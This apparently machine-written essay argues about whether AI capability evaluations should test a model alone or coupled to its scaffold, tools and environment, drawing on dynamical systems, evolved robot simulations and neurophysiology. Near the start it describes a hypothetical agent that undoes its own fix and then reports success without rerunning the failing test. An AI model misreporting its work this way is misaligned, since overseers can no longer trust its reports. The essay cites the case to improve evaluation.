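# Should AI capability evaluations test the model alone or the model coupled to its tools and environment?

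## The question and the argument behind it

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as prove a theorem, repair a program or find a flaw in a company's security. Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a system and with which safeguards, and customers and regulators use them to compare systems. For years, evaluators mostly gave language models a fixed set of written questions and scored the replies. Language models now do much of their work as agents. Software gives the model information, runs the commands it writes, shows it the results and prompts it for the next command, sometimes for hours. It is an open question whether testing the model alone still shows what the model and its software can do together.

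A failing software test shows the difference between the two kinds of evaluation. An evaluator can give a model the faulty function and the error message in a prompt and ask what is wrong. A competent model answers that the token expiry check uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and scores full marks. The evaluator can also give the same model a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the project's files and some memory of its earlier steps, and tell it to make the test pass. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) describe a hypothetical run of this sort in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. The agent runs the test, reads the files, diagnoses the fault correctly and edits the file. The next run fails differently, so the agent edits the file again, overwriting part of its earlier edit and restoring the original mistake. It then reports success without rerunning the test. An evaluator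 who scored each call separately could judge every one reasonable, even though the program was still broken. The failure depended on the state of a file that the agent had changed, and the prompt-only evaluation included no such file.

### What goes into an agent

The *model* is the trained network. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it maps a text input to a probability distribution over outputs. The model runs only when another program gives it an input. That program is the *scaffold*, often called the harness, which builds the model's inputs, carries out its actions and keeps its memory. *Tools* are programs the model can call through the scaffold, such as a shell, a browser or a search engine. An *agent* is a model running inside a scaffold that lets it act repeatedly. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) distinguishes agents by their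 use of feedback, so a script that never revises its behaviour as observations change does not count as one, however many tools it calls. The *environment* is everything the agent's actions can change and its inputs can describe, including files, websites, people and other agents.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the loop out formally. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $e_t$ and gives off a raw signal, for instance the output of a command. The scaffold turns that signal into an observation and then assembles the context $c_t$, the text that the model actually receives, out of the goal, the observations so far and whatever it has kept in memory. The model produces a proposal,

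$$y_t \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t),$$

and the scaffold decides what to do with it. If it executes an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state,

$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of the possible next states, and the loop begins again.

In a *model-alone evaluation*, the evaluator fixes the contexts beforehand, so the model's outputs don't affect later contexts. In a *coupled evaluation*, $c_{t+1}$ depends on $e_{t+1}$, and therefore on what the model did at step $t$. The scoring usually changes too. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the sentence "I have booked the flight" from the final state of the environment, which shows whether a booking exists.

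*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a *capability* roughly as something a system would usually succeed at if it tried, and a *propensity* as something it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to explain how to build a biological weapon but reliably decline to do so. *Elicitation* is the effort an evaluator spends on prompts, scaffold, tools and computing time to bring a capability out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that many evaluators treat an agent's score as a lower bound because better elicitation can always reveal more. When an agent fails a task, the cause may be the scaffold rather than the model.

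### Nobody tests the weights alone

The phrase "testing the model alone" is slightly misleading, because weights by themselves produce no answers. An evaluator has to choose the wording and layout of the prompt, how to sample words from the model's probabilities, and how to extract an answer, and each choice can change the score. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect evidence that models change their answers, often strongly, after edits that preserve the prompt's meaning, and that larger models and further training do not remove the effect. Results can also vary wildly when the same system repeats the same task, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) switched off step-by-step reasoning for some models and read their choices from the probability each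 model gave to every listed option, but let OpenAI's GPT-6.1 reason and then name its choice. They therefore describe their results as a comparison of interfaces, which cannot isolate the networks behind them.

The evaluator therefore has to decide how much of the loop to include. A bare written question includes almost none of it. In TaskBench, a benchmark described in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the model writes a complete plan of tool calls, but nobody executes it. The survey calls such settings open-loop because the model sees one initial observation and gets no feedback. Li and colleagues go a little further. They show a model the history of a half-finished run and every permitted next action, record its choice, and stop there. Going beyond that requires an environment that responds, which may be one the evaluator can reset, like the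 interactive environments of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a live service, or a laboratory where mistakes are hard to undo. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat this as a separate scale from how much authority the agent holds and how long its tasks last. In their view, a score always belongs to a configured system, which consists of a model, a scaffold, an environment, and a user or institution that delegates the task.

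### Where the argument comes from

The argument for including more of a model's tools and environment in an evaluation resembles an older one from embodied cognition, the school of cognitive science that counts body and surroundings among the causes of intelligent behaviour. In *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, Beer (1995) modelled an agent and its environment as coupled dynamical systems, meaning that each changes over time in a way that depends on the other's state, and attributed the agent's behaviour to both together. In a talk two decades later, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer said that the proper unit of analysis is the entire brain-body-environment system rather than the brain.

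Beer sought to explain behaviour, not to test AI products, and most of the work of connecting the two remains to be done. The closest work comes from engineering. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's run as a closed-loop dynamical process and conclude that benchmark scores are not comparable between models unless the scaffold is known, but they reason from control theory. Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology and neuroscience for a list of mental faculties to test. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies enactivism, a branch of the embodied school, to the evaluation of generative AI, but focuses more on responsible use and moral judgement than on what an agent can accomplish. Upreti and colleagues acknowledge that they share a vocabulary with the embodied tradition but decline its larger claims about what cognition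 is. They offer only measurements, which can be used whether or not one accepts those claims.

### The four steps

Put together from these pieces, the argument for coupled evaluation runs as follows.

1. Some behaviour belongs to a coupled system and does not show in its parts when they are isolated.
2. A model in a scaffold is coupled to its environment in the relevant sense.
3. The coupling changes capabilities or risks by amounts that matter to decisions.
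4. No cheaper test of the model alone would have revealed the change.

Step 1 is the general claim that coupling one dynamical system to another creates a new, larger system, whose often novel behaviour can be observed only while the two are coupled. *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience* (2026) makes this claim about nervous systems. If it were false, studying each part alone thoroughly enough would always suffice, and testing the whole would at most save effort. The claim is modest, since it covers only some behaviour and doesn't specify which.

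Suppose instead that step 2 fails because an agent's loop through text and software differs in some essential way from an animal's loop through muscles and senses. Evaluators could then no longer draw on embodied cognition for support, but they might still need coupled tests. A calculator improves an agent's arithmetic whether or not the exchange between the two has any interesting dynamics, so an evaluator who withheld the calculator would underestimate the agent. Without step 2, the argument would lose its theoretical explanation and perhaps its ability to predict where surprises will turn up, but steps 3 and 4 would still support the practical case.

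Step 3 has to be settled by measurement. If a model's written answers always closely predicted the agent's results, evaluators could ignore the coupling even if it were real. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this. It tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on the 198 science questions of the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, both directly and inside each of three scaffolds. The model got 159 right when answering directly. Each scaffold solved between 8 and 13 questions that the direct answers had missed, but lost between 18 and 36 that they had got right, so every scaffold lowered the total. One of the three, ZeroClaw, lowered Qwen's scores on all five question-answering benchmarks in the study but raised those of another model, Gemma-4-31B, on all five. Answering such questions requires little interaction with an environment, so these results are better evidence about scaffolds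 than about environments, but they do show that a scaffold can make a model perform worse.

How large a change must be to matter depends on the decision. A few percentage points could change the decision for a system just under a developer's danger threshold, but not for one far below it.

Step 4 is the easiest to forget, and two experiments show how it can fail. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) let two identical copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, exchange messages. Running alone, each copy produced one category of output in about 4 percent of rounds. A copy that received the other's messages produced it in about 25 percent, even when the sender ignored all its replies. A recording of messages from a third copy had a comparable effect, so two-way influence was not required, and an evaluator with the right script could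 have found the behaviour by testing one model on fixed inputs. However, the evaluator would have to know which script to use, and letting the systems interact may be how one finds out.

The half-finished runs used by Li, Krishnan and Padman raise the same problem for step 4 with a far stronger model. For each situation, they asked the model to choose an action and to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. GPT-6.1 chose an acceptable action in 88 percent of nearly 20,000 situations. In 85 percent of the cases where it chose wrongly, it answered every factual question correctly. The frozen test thus exposed a gap between knowing the situation and acting well in it, which one might have expected only a live trial to reveal. Such a test cannot cover the situations a model's own mistakes would lead it into, because most of the states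 came from simulated environments, where scripted experts and deliberately faulty variants of them had produced the histories.

If step 4 fails for some capability, the coupled test of that capability is still valid but a poor use of money, and the evaluator should run the cheaper test of the model alone.

### A strong conclusion and a weaker one

People who accept the four steps may draw a strong conclusion or a weaker one. The strong conclusion is that every capability evaluation must test the model together with its tools and environment. The weaker one is that claims about deployed agents need evidence from such tests, but claims about models can rest on tests of the model alone.

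The strong conclusion does not follow even if all four steps are true, because they concern only some behaviours and some changes, and a rule for every evaluation needs premises about all of them. It also has counterexamples. Burnell and colleagues come close to endorsing it. They think the best approach is to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because a model-only score will be less and less informative about how a deployed system performs. But they also describe two problems with this approach. If a system can search the internet, a test of how much history it remembers will measure its searching instead. And crediting the model with whatever its scaffold achieves is like concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. For some questions, a careful evaluator therefore removes the tools and environment because they would distort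 the result.

Burnell and colleagues also say that tests of separate mental abilities are no substitute for end-to-end trials when a system is about to be deployed in a particular setting, which is in effect the weaker conclusion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young set capability tests aside and reach a similar conclusion about propensities. They argue that inferring an agent's conduct from a model's answers to written scenarios requires assuming that the answers carry over to the model in any relevant scaffold. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization and find it implausible, though they concede that the evidence so far is preliminary. Likewise, anyone who infers an agent's capabilities from a model's score needs to give some reason to think that the score predicts them.

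The weaker conclusion also requires evaluators to say which agent they mean. This is becoming harder. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes that agents are gaining the ability to modify their own scaffolds, and the model's name then no longer identifies the system under test. A claim about a deployed agent needs coupled evidence only where evidence that is easier to obtain would not be enough, so the weaker conclusion still depends on whether step 4 holds for each capability.

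## How coupling produces behaviour that no part shows alone

Step 1 is about dynamical systems in general, so solving small systems by hand can settle whether coupling produces behaviour that the isolated parts lack. The solutions also show how much of that behaviour an investigator could have predicted from the parts.

A dynamical system is a set of quantities, its *state*, with a rule for how they change over time. The state has to include everything in the system that affects what happens next. A pendulum's state is its angle and velocity, because the angle alone doesn't show which way it is swinging. The number of quantities in the state is the system's *dimension*, so a pendulum has dimension two.

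### An agent and its environment as two equations

Beer's framework in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (1995) comes down to two equations. With $x$ for the agent's state and $y$ for the environment's, where each may contain many numbers, they are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, S(y)), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = g(y, M(x)).$$

The sensing function $S$ picks out what the environment passes to the agent, and the motor function $M$ picks out what the agent passes back. When a driver brakes for an obstacle, $y$ includes the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, $S(y)$ is what the driver sees, and $M(x)$ is the pressure on the pedal.

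Weinstein (2025), in *GG-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, gives the version for time that moves in steps. The environment changes in response to the agent's action, the agent senses the result, and the agent's internal state changes in turn:

$$y_{t+1} = g(y_t, M(x_t)), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, S(y_{t+1})).$$

Control theory and reinforcement learning use the same model with different notation. Weinstein also points out a weakness in it. If the agent gains a limb, the modeller has to redefine its actions, its sensing and even the environment's states, which include the positions of the body. The old equations don't determine the new ones, so a result about one agent in one environment does not automatically carry over to a different pairing.

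Suppose the agent's actions have no effect, so that the second equation becomes $dy/dt = g(y)$. The environment still influences the agent, but only as a *one-way input*. An experimenter could record $S(y)$ over time and play it to any other agent, and the recording would work as well as the live environment. With *two-way coupling*, the recording is valid only for an agent that acts exactly as the first one did. *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese, 2020) illustrates the difference with a well-known experiment in which two-month-old infants interacted with their mothers over live video. When the experimenters replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother's earlier behaviour, the infants became distressed and distracted.

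### Two pairs that can be solved by hand

Take a single unit that obeys $x' = -x$, where the prime means rate of change. Whatever value it starts from, it shrinks towards zero as $e^{-t}$. A second unit, $y' = -y$, does the same. Now let each unit feed the other:

$$x' = -x + 2y, \qquad y' = 2x - y.$$

Adding the two equations gives $(x+y)' = x+y$, and subtracting them gives $(x-y)' = -3(x-y)$. The sum grows as $e^{t}$ and the difference decays as $e^{-3t}$. The rates 1 and −3 are the system's *eigenvalues*. If $x$ starts at 1 and $y$ at 0, then at $t = 3$ both are about 10 and still growing. Without the coupling, $x$ would have fallen to 0.05. Each unit still loses its own value at the old rate, but it also receives twice the value of the other, so the pair gains faster than it loses.

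Reversing the sign of one connection gives a different result:

$$x' = -x - 2y, \qquad y' = 2x - y.$$

The eigenvalues are now $-1 \pm 2i$. The real part, −1, makes the pair decay, and the imaginary part makes it rotate as it decays. From the same starting point, the solution is $x = e^{-t}\cos 2t$ and $y = e^{-t}\sin 2t$. The pair spirals in to rest, and $x$ passes through zero repeatedly, which it could never do alone. Each turn takes $\pi$ units of time and reduces the amplitude to about 4 percent of its value at the start of the turn.

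Both pairs are cases of $x' = -x + ay$ and $y' = bx - y$, whose eigenvalues are $-1 \pm \sqrt{ab}$. The eigenvalues depend only on $ab$, the strength of the influence once round the loop, which is 4 in the first pair and −4 in the second. If $ab$ lies between 0 and 1, the pair still decays without oscillating, so coupling alone does not guarantee divergence or oscillation. If $b$ is zero, the influence runs one way and both eigenvalues are −1, so without the loop the pair can neither diverge nor spiral. With $a = 2$, for example, a $y$ that starts at 1 pushes $x$ from 0 up to about 0.74, after which both fade.

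These examples are enough to establish step 1, but they also limit what one may conclude from it. Each unit only decays when run by itself, yet a few lines of algebra can still derive the divergence and the spiral from the parts and their connections. An investigator who fed each unit a range of inputs would discover that it obeys $x' = -x + \text{input}$, and could then predict the behaviour of any pair from its wiring diagram. Running each unit in isolation misses this because it leaves out the unit's response to input. For a large nonlinear system, the calculation may be hopeless even when every part is known, and running the whole system may then be the only practical way to find out how it behaves.

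The kind of coupling matters as much as its strength. *Diffusive* coupling pulls each unit towards the other's value, as heat flows between two rooms. Coupling the decaying units this way with strength $\alpha$ gives eigenvalues $-1$ and $-1-2\alpha$, so the pair always settles. *Chaotic behavior in diffusively coupled systems* (Nijholt, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) explains that the outcome can be different when each unit has more variables. In the early 1950s Alan Turing proposed that diffusion could produce oscillation in developing organisms. In the mid-1970s Stephen Smale constructed two four-variable units that each come to rest alone but oscillate together once the coupling is strong enough. This is surprising because weak coupling leaves the resting state stable and very strong coupling tends to restore it, so the new behaviour has to arise at some strength in between.

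Nijholt and colleagues prove that networks of such units can also become chaotic, moving irregularly forever without repeating. Their theorem requires each unit to have at least four variables and, near its resting state, three mutually perpendicular directions in which a small disturbance grows for a while before dying away. The network must not be too symmetric; the simplest that qualifies is a star, in which one unit connects to all the others. If these conditions hold and the units' nonlinear terms can be adjusted, the theorem guarantees that some coupling produces chaos, but not that every coupling does. An investigator can check for the temporary growth in one unit alone, so testing an isolated unit can show that coupling might produce chaos, even though the unit is never chaotic by itself.

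### Why the number of dimensions matters

In the long run many systems settle into an *attractor*, a set of states towards which nearby states move. A pendulum with friction ends at a *fixed point*, hanging still. A pendulum clock ends in a *limit cycle*, a closed loop of states that repeats indefinitely. *The dynamics of perception and action* identifies the attractors of a coupled agent and environment with stable solutions to a task, such as keeping a ball bouncing on a racquet. Chaotic attractors are a third kind. The state stays within bounds but never repeats, and two nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different places. The *largest Lyapunov exponent*, $\lambda$, measures how fast that happens. A small initial distance $d_0$ between two states grows roughly as

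$$d(t) \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

so a positive exponent is a sign of chaos and a negative one means that differences die out.

The dimension of a system limits which attractors it can have. Suppose a single real variable follows $dx/dt = f(x)$. If it rises through the value 5, then $f(5)$ is positive. To oscillate, it would have to come back down through 5 later, which requires $f(5)$ to be negative. Since $f(5)$ cannot be both, the variable can only move in one direction, either toward a fixed point or without limit.

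With two variables, the state moves in a plane, where loops are possible but chaos is not. Two paths cannot cross, because the state where they met would have two different futures. Suppose a path stays within bounds and returns close to a place it has already visited. The stretch between the two visits, closed off by a short line across the gap, forms a fence, and states can cross that line in only one direction. The path is now confined to one side of the fence, and each later visit falls further along the line in the same direction. The visits converge, so the path winds ever closer to a closed loop. If there are fixed points, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem allows only two other outcomes, in which the path comes to rest at a fixed point or approaches a chain of fixed points joined by other paths. In three dimensions, a path can pass over or under itself, so the fence no longer confines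 it and chaos becomes possible.

The theorem covers only smooth rules in continuous time that do not change over time. In discrete time, one variable is enough for chaos, as in the rule that replaces $x$ with $4x(1-x)$ at every step. The theorem also excludes systems with jumps. A bouncing ball, for example, has two variables, height and velocity, and its velocity instantly reverses and shrinks each time it lands. The ball comes to rest, but Llibre and Santana (2024), in *Limit cycles and chaos in planar hybrid systems*, proved that some other two-variable systems with jumps are chaotic. In their system, the state circles a centre in each of two half-planes, and a quadratic rule moves it along the border whenever it gets there. *Poincaré-Bendixson Theorem for Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that under certain conditions a system with jumps still approaches a loop, and shows that chaos can appear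 when some of those conditions fail. In its example, the state drifts to the right at constant speed until a jump sends it back, and the chaos comes entirely from the jump.

Proponents of whole-system analysis can argue from these limits. A part with one dimension cannot oscillate in isolation, so if it oscillates when coupled, some of the variables responsible must lie outside it.

### Two robots with one neuron each

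*The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) applies this dimension argument in a simulation to address a philosophical dispute over whether coupling a thing to a mind makes it part of that mind. Beer had already made a two-neuron network chaotic by driving it with a sine wave. This is consistent with the theorem because the phase of the wave acts as a third variable, but the network did not affect the wave. Froese and colleagues wanted a case in which the input also depended on the agent.

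They simulated two circular robots on an empty, unbounded plane. Each robot has two wheels and two sound sensors, and emits a constant tone that only the other robot hears. The sound weakens with the square of the distance, and weakens further when it has to pass through the listener's body, so the sensors carry some information about direction. When the robots collide, they momentarily swap velocities. The controller is a small neural network of a standard type. With a single neuron it reduces to

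$$\tau \frac{ds}{dt} = -s + w\,\sigma(s+\theta) + I,$$

where $s$ is the neuron's activation, $\tau$ sets how slowly it changes, $w$ is the strength of its connection to itself, $\theta$ is a constant, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and $I$ is the input from the sensors.

Froese and colleagues set the parameters with an evolutionary algorithm. They started with a population of 100 candidate controllers, tried each from ten random starting arrangements, and favoured those whose robots got close to each other quickly and stayed close. Each robot began with three neurons. Once the robots could find each other reliably, the researchers disconnected one neuron, evolved the controllers for a few dozen generations until they worked again, and then did the same with another. To their surprise, one neuron per robot was enough. It drives one wheel while the other turns at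 a constant rate, and the robots spiral towards each other and bump.

To study the long-term behaviour, Froese and colleagues ran the simulation for 3,000 units of time, ten times the length of an evolutionary trial, and analysed the activation of one robot's neuron. The activation oscillated without exactly repeating, and its largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.091. In isolation, the same neuron's activation quickly settled to a fixed point, and the exponent was −0.414. If these exponents are rates per unit of simulated time, a small difference doubles about every 7.6 units in the coupled case and halves about every 1.7 units in isolation. A standard method for estimating how many variables underlie a recorded signal gave three. A test of whether the signal follows a fixed rule gave 0.93, where a perfectly deterministic signal scores 1. Froese and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simulation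 advancing in small steps.

They also repeated the run without collisions. It matched the original run until the point where the robots had first bumped, at about 175 units. The robots then slid into each other and came to rest with their centres exactly on top of one another, and both neurons settled to a fixed point.

Counting the variables makes the result less mysterious. Each robot has one neuron, two coordinates of position and one heading, so the pair has eight variables. The sound travels instantly and the bodies have no inertia, so neither adds any more. Since the plane is empty and looks the same everywhere, only the robots' relative arrangement matters, which removes three variables. The remaining five are the two activations, the distance between the robots, and the direction in which each one hears the other. Five variables are more than enough for chaos, but they don't guarantee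 it, since the pair without collisions had the same five and came to rest.

### Collisions, time steps and a single solution

Froese and colleagues argue that the chaotic neuron must belong to a larger system because chaos requires at least three dimensions. But that requirement holds for smooth systems, and a collision is an abrupt change. As Llibre and Santana's result illustrates, chaos in a system with abrupt changes does not by itself prove that there are three dimensions. Their conclusion about the neuron still holds, because counting the variables establishes it directly. The isolated neuron also never collides with anything, so it is a smooth one-variable system and cannot even oscillate. The dimension argument depends only on the oscillation, which is visible in the recorded activity, whereas the chaos is estimated from a finite recording.

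It is harder to say whether the motion is truly chaotic. Alvarez-Ramírez (2026), in *On distinguishing genuine from spurious chaos in planar singular and nonsmooth systems*, recommends accepting a report of chaos only if the chaos persists with a shorter time step, higher precision and slightly different parameters. Froese and colleagues used a step of 0.1 and report no run with a shorter one. Checking a shorter step matters more than usual here because the bodies have no inertia, so the swapped velocities act only at the moment of contact, which presumably lasts one step in the simulation. If so, the length of each rebound depends partly on the step size, and without the rebounds there is no sustained oscillation.

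The result comes from one evolved solution, so it shows that coupling can produce this behaviour but not how often it does. Froese and colleagues say that they did not search the possibilities systematically, and that they do not expect coupled one-variable systems in general to behave in this way.

*Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* (Candadai, Setzler and colleagues, 2019) partly fills this gap with 100 separate evolutionary runs. The robots had two neurons each and could vary the loudness of their signals. The experimenters gave them no task and selected them for *neural entropy*, a measure of how evenly a neuron's activity spreads over its possible values. Pairs that could interact consistently evolved higher entropy than robots that evolved alone. When the experimenters switched off the sensors of robots from the interacting pairs, their entropy fell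 below that of the robots that evolved alone. High entropy does not imply chaos, because the values of a perfectly regular signal can also be widely spread.

Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021), in *Shrunken Social Brains?*, also measured dimension, using the best robots from ten runs per condition. On average, the activity of two-neuron robots had an estimated dimension above two when they interacted and below two when they were isolated. For three-neuron robots, the average was above three when they interacted and below three when they were isolated. The rise in dimension is therefore not peculiar to one solution. But the isolated robots received no input, so the comparison cannot show whether the interacting robots benefited from a responsive partner or simply from receiving input.

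### Replacing the partner with a recording

Froese and colleagues' neuron was incapable of irregular motion only when it had no input. Given its starting value and its input, the equation for $s$ fixes everything the neuron does. If one recorded the exact signal that reached it during the coupled run and fed that signal to an identical neuron on its own, the second neuron would go through the same irregular motions without a partner, body or collisions. Similarly, recorded messages in the GPT-2 experiment had much the same effect as live ones. But the isolated neuron cannot generate the recording, so in practice somebody has to run the coupled system to obtain it.

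Candadai and colleagues tried a more demanding substitution, replacing the partner with a "ghost" that replayed its recorded movements rather than the recorded sensor signal. The live robot could still change what it heard by moving, but the ghost never reacted. In the pair they describe most fully, the two robots had entropies of 0.76 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 when both were live. With a ghost for a partner, the live robot's entropy dropped to 0.47, and it moved in a much simpler pattern. Most of the other robots lost entropy too. Candadai and colleagues conclude that the complexity came from mutual adjustment and not merely from a complex stimulus.

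The robots in this experiment may have done badly because the situation was new to them, since they had evolved with responsive partners and met a ghost only in the test. To examine this possibility, Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues (2020) let some robots evolve with a ghost from the start. They gave all their robots three neurons, so that even an isolated network had enough dimensions for chaos. The robots that evolved with a ghost reached significantly higher neural entropy than those that evolved with live partners. A rich one-way input can apparently raise neural entropy as much as two-way coupling, if the system has had time to adapt to it. However, the robots that evolved with a ghost also moved significantly more regularly than those with live partners. The study compared ten runs with a ghost, all using the same recordings, against a hundred with live partners, so the size of these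 differences is uncertain. Still, an investigator who measured only neural entropy would have missed the difference in movement and judged the recording a full substitute for a live partner.

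## What whole-system analysis explains, and the objections to it

The simulated robots that found each other by sound showed that coupling can produce new behaviour, but that behaviour was simple. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) studied an agent that has to tell two kinds of object apart, and tried to explain fully how it does so. He had already defended using simulation for this purpose in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents* (Beer, 2002), noting that no experimental animal yet allowed researchers to study nervous system, body and environment all at once. He proposed starting with "frictionless brains", models as idealised as the frictionless planes of physics.

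### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Each trial takes place in a two-dimensional world. A circle or a diamond falls at constant speed towards the agent, which can only move left and right along the bottom. The agent should finish underneath a circle and well away from a diamond. It has seven sensors, each of which responds to how near the object is along one line of sight. The sensors feed seven sensory neurons, which feed five interneurons, which drive two motor neurons. The difference between the motor neurons' outputs sets the agent's speed and direction. An evolutionary algorithm chose the connection strengths, which then stay fixed, so the agent learns nothing during a trial. Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out the model's sixteen equations: one for each of the fourteen neurons, one for the agent's horizontal position and one for the object's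 height.

As the object falls, the agent looks at it while moving from side to side several times, then settles beneath it or off to one side. Nobody designed this *active scanning*, and it is not obvious from the equations.

Beer explained the scanning at three levels, from the whole system down to the neurons. At the top level, he followed the combined state of neurons, body and object over time. In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the study, Clark highlights a plot with one variable of each kind: the object's height, the agent's horizontal position relative to it, and the output of a single interneuron. Beer also defined the agent's decision as an irreversible commitment to catch or avoid the object, and found that it comes very near the moment of action.

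At the middle level, Beer treated the agent and its environment as two systems and studied how each affects the other. If the object stopped in mid-air, so that the sensory input stayed constant, the network would settle and the agent would reach a steady horizontal velocity. Beer worked out this velocity for every relative position and made one map for circles and another for diamonds, with regions where the agent would head towards the object and regions where it would head away. The moving agent lags behind its map because its neurons take time to respond. If it crosses an "away" region quickly, it overshoots, and if it lingers there, it turns round. Scanning is a sequence of these overshoots and reversals. The maps can also be used to predict that shrinking the central region will make the agent avoid more objects, both those it should avoid and those it should catch, while enlarging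 the region will make it catch more.

At the lowest level, Beer traced the map for circles to individual neurons. One of the five interneurons plays no significant part. Each of the other four contributes a map, and the sum of these maps is close to the agent's map.

Each point on these maps shows how the agent responds to a fixed input, much as a written question tests how a model responds to a fixed prompt. The maps don't show scanning, because it arises only when the agent's movements change what its sensors receive. But Beer could not have explained scanning without the maps, so a large part of his whole-system explanation came from analyzing the agent under fixed inputs.

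Watching a whole system succeed may not reveal how it succeeds. In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick evolved several agents for an earlier version of Beer's task. All of them relied on width to tell circles from diamonds, though Beer had speculated that such agents might distinguish smooth objects from pointed ones. The circles were 30 units across and the diamonds were 42.4 units from corner to corner. The agent Fitzpatrick analysed avoided a circle enlarged to 42.4 units and caught a diamond shrunk to 30.

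Fitzpatrick worked out the mechanism by switching the object's shape in mid-fall, showing single sensors the opposite shape from the rest, and nudging single neurons at different times. On any one trial, only two of the seven sensors played a significant role in telling the shapes apart. Only two of the five intermediate neurons could reverse the agent's choice when nudged, and only during a short period. When he gave circles and diamonds the same width, he had limited success in evolving an agent that could tell them apart. An evaluator who had only recorded success on the original task would have credited the agent with recognising shapes.

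### What an isolated nervous system can still do

*The brain has a body* (Chiel and Beer, 1997) applies the same outlook to animals, arguing that normal behaviour requires continuous feedback between nervous system, body and environment. Physiologists can test this by removing part of a nervous system, keeping it alive in salt solution and recording the commands it would have sent to the muscles. The isolated tissue receives no timing information from the senses, so it must be generating any rhythm itself (Marder, 2001).

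A less drastic experiment removes only some of the feedback. Locusts have four stretch receptors at their wing hinges, which fire once or twice at the top of each stroke. *A Stretch Reflex Controlling Wingbeat Frequency* reports that removing all four cut the wingbeat to about half its normal rate, while disturbing only the timing of their signals left the rate unchanged. The flight circuit therefore needed the input to keep up its normal rate, but not the precise exchange that usually produces it. Timing does have other effects, since Reye and Pearson (1988) found that rhythmic stimulation of these receptors can pull the flight rhythm into step with it.

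A leech's nervous system can coordinate the many body segments involved in crawling, even without feedback from the body. *Intersegmental Interactions Give Rise to a Global Network* presents evidence that this coordination depends mainly on connections between the segments' circuits. Each circuit could produce a rhythm by itself, but the connections join the circuits into one network and make each less independent. Sensory feedback still modulates the animal's behavior.

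Chiel, Ting and colleagues (2009), in *The Brain in Its Body*, report that the *ganglia*, or clusters of neurons, that generate the feeding rhythm of the sea slug *Aplysia* produce a slower rhythm when isolated from the body. The slug bites, swallows and rejects food with the same muscles, which push a grasper forward and pull it back. In the intact animal, sensory feedback triggers the change from one phase of this movement to the next. Isolated ganglia still switch between phases, but each phase lasts longer because only slower processes within the ganglia can end it.

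Isolated tissue can often still produce a usable pattern. Marder notes that many preparations generate *fictive motor patterns*, which would drive the muscles if they were present. Ryckebusch (1994) used a drug to make isolated locust ganglia produce rhythms that would suit the movement of single legs during walking. Related animals can differ, however. An isolated cockroach nervous system can produce a pattern suited to walking, but a stick insect's does so only with feedback from the body.

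Marder also warns that an isolated piece of tissue can contain a rhythm-generating circuit even if it is silent. The circuit may need a chemical to start it, like the drug in Ryckebusch's experiments. AI evaluators face the same problem with elicitation, since a model that fails a test in isolation may have the capability but have lacked the right prompt.

Even a good match during steady movement can hide a dependence on feedback. Isolated spinal cords of lampreys and salamanders produce patterns like those of normal locomotion. But *A computational neural model that incorporates both intrinsic dynamics and sensory feedback* points out that such circuits alone cannot explain how people react to unexpected disturbances while walking. Physiologists therefore check the match for each behaviour. In *Phase-specific premotor inhibition modulates leech rhythmic motor output* (2026), researchers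 painted nine dots along the backs of leeches and filmed them crawling to find out whether the rhythm of a single ganglion resembled the animal's steps.

### Varying the strength of the coupling

An experimenter who removes a receptor cuts a connection completely, but a simulation can vary its strength gradually. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, did this with an existing model of a child on a swing. Two of its variables describe the swing's angle and angular velocity, and two more describe how far the child's body extends and how fast, $v$. The fifth is a neural force $u$ that acts on the body and obeys

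$$\frac{du}{dt} = \phi\,(A\tanh(\rho v) - u).$$

Here $\phi$ sets how quickly $u$ responds, $\rho$ sets the neuron's sensitivity, and $A$ is the strength of the sensory coupling. $\tanh$ levels off for large inputs. If $v$ stays constant, $u$ settles at a fixed value, so the neural part cannot oscillate on its own.

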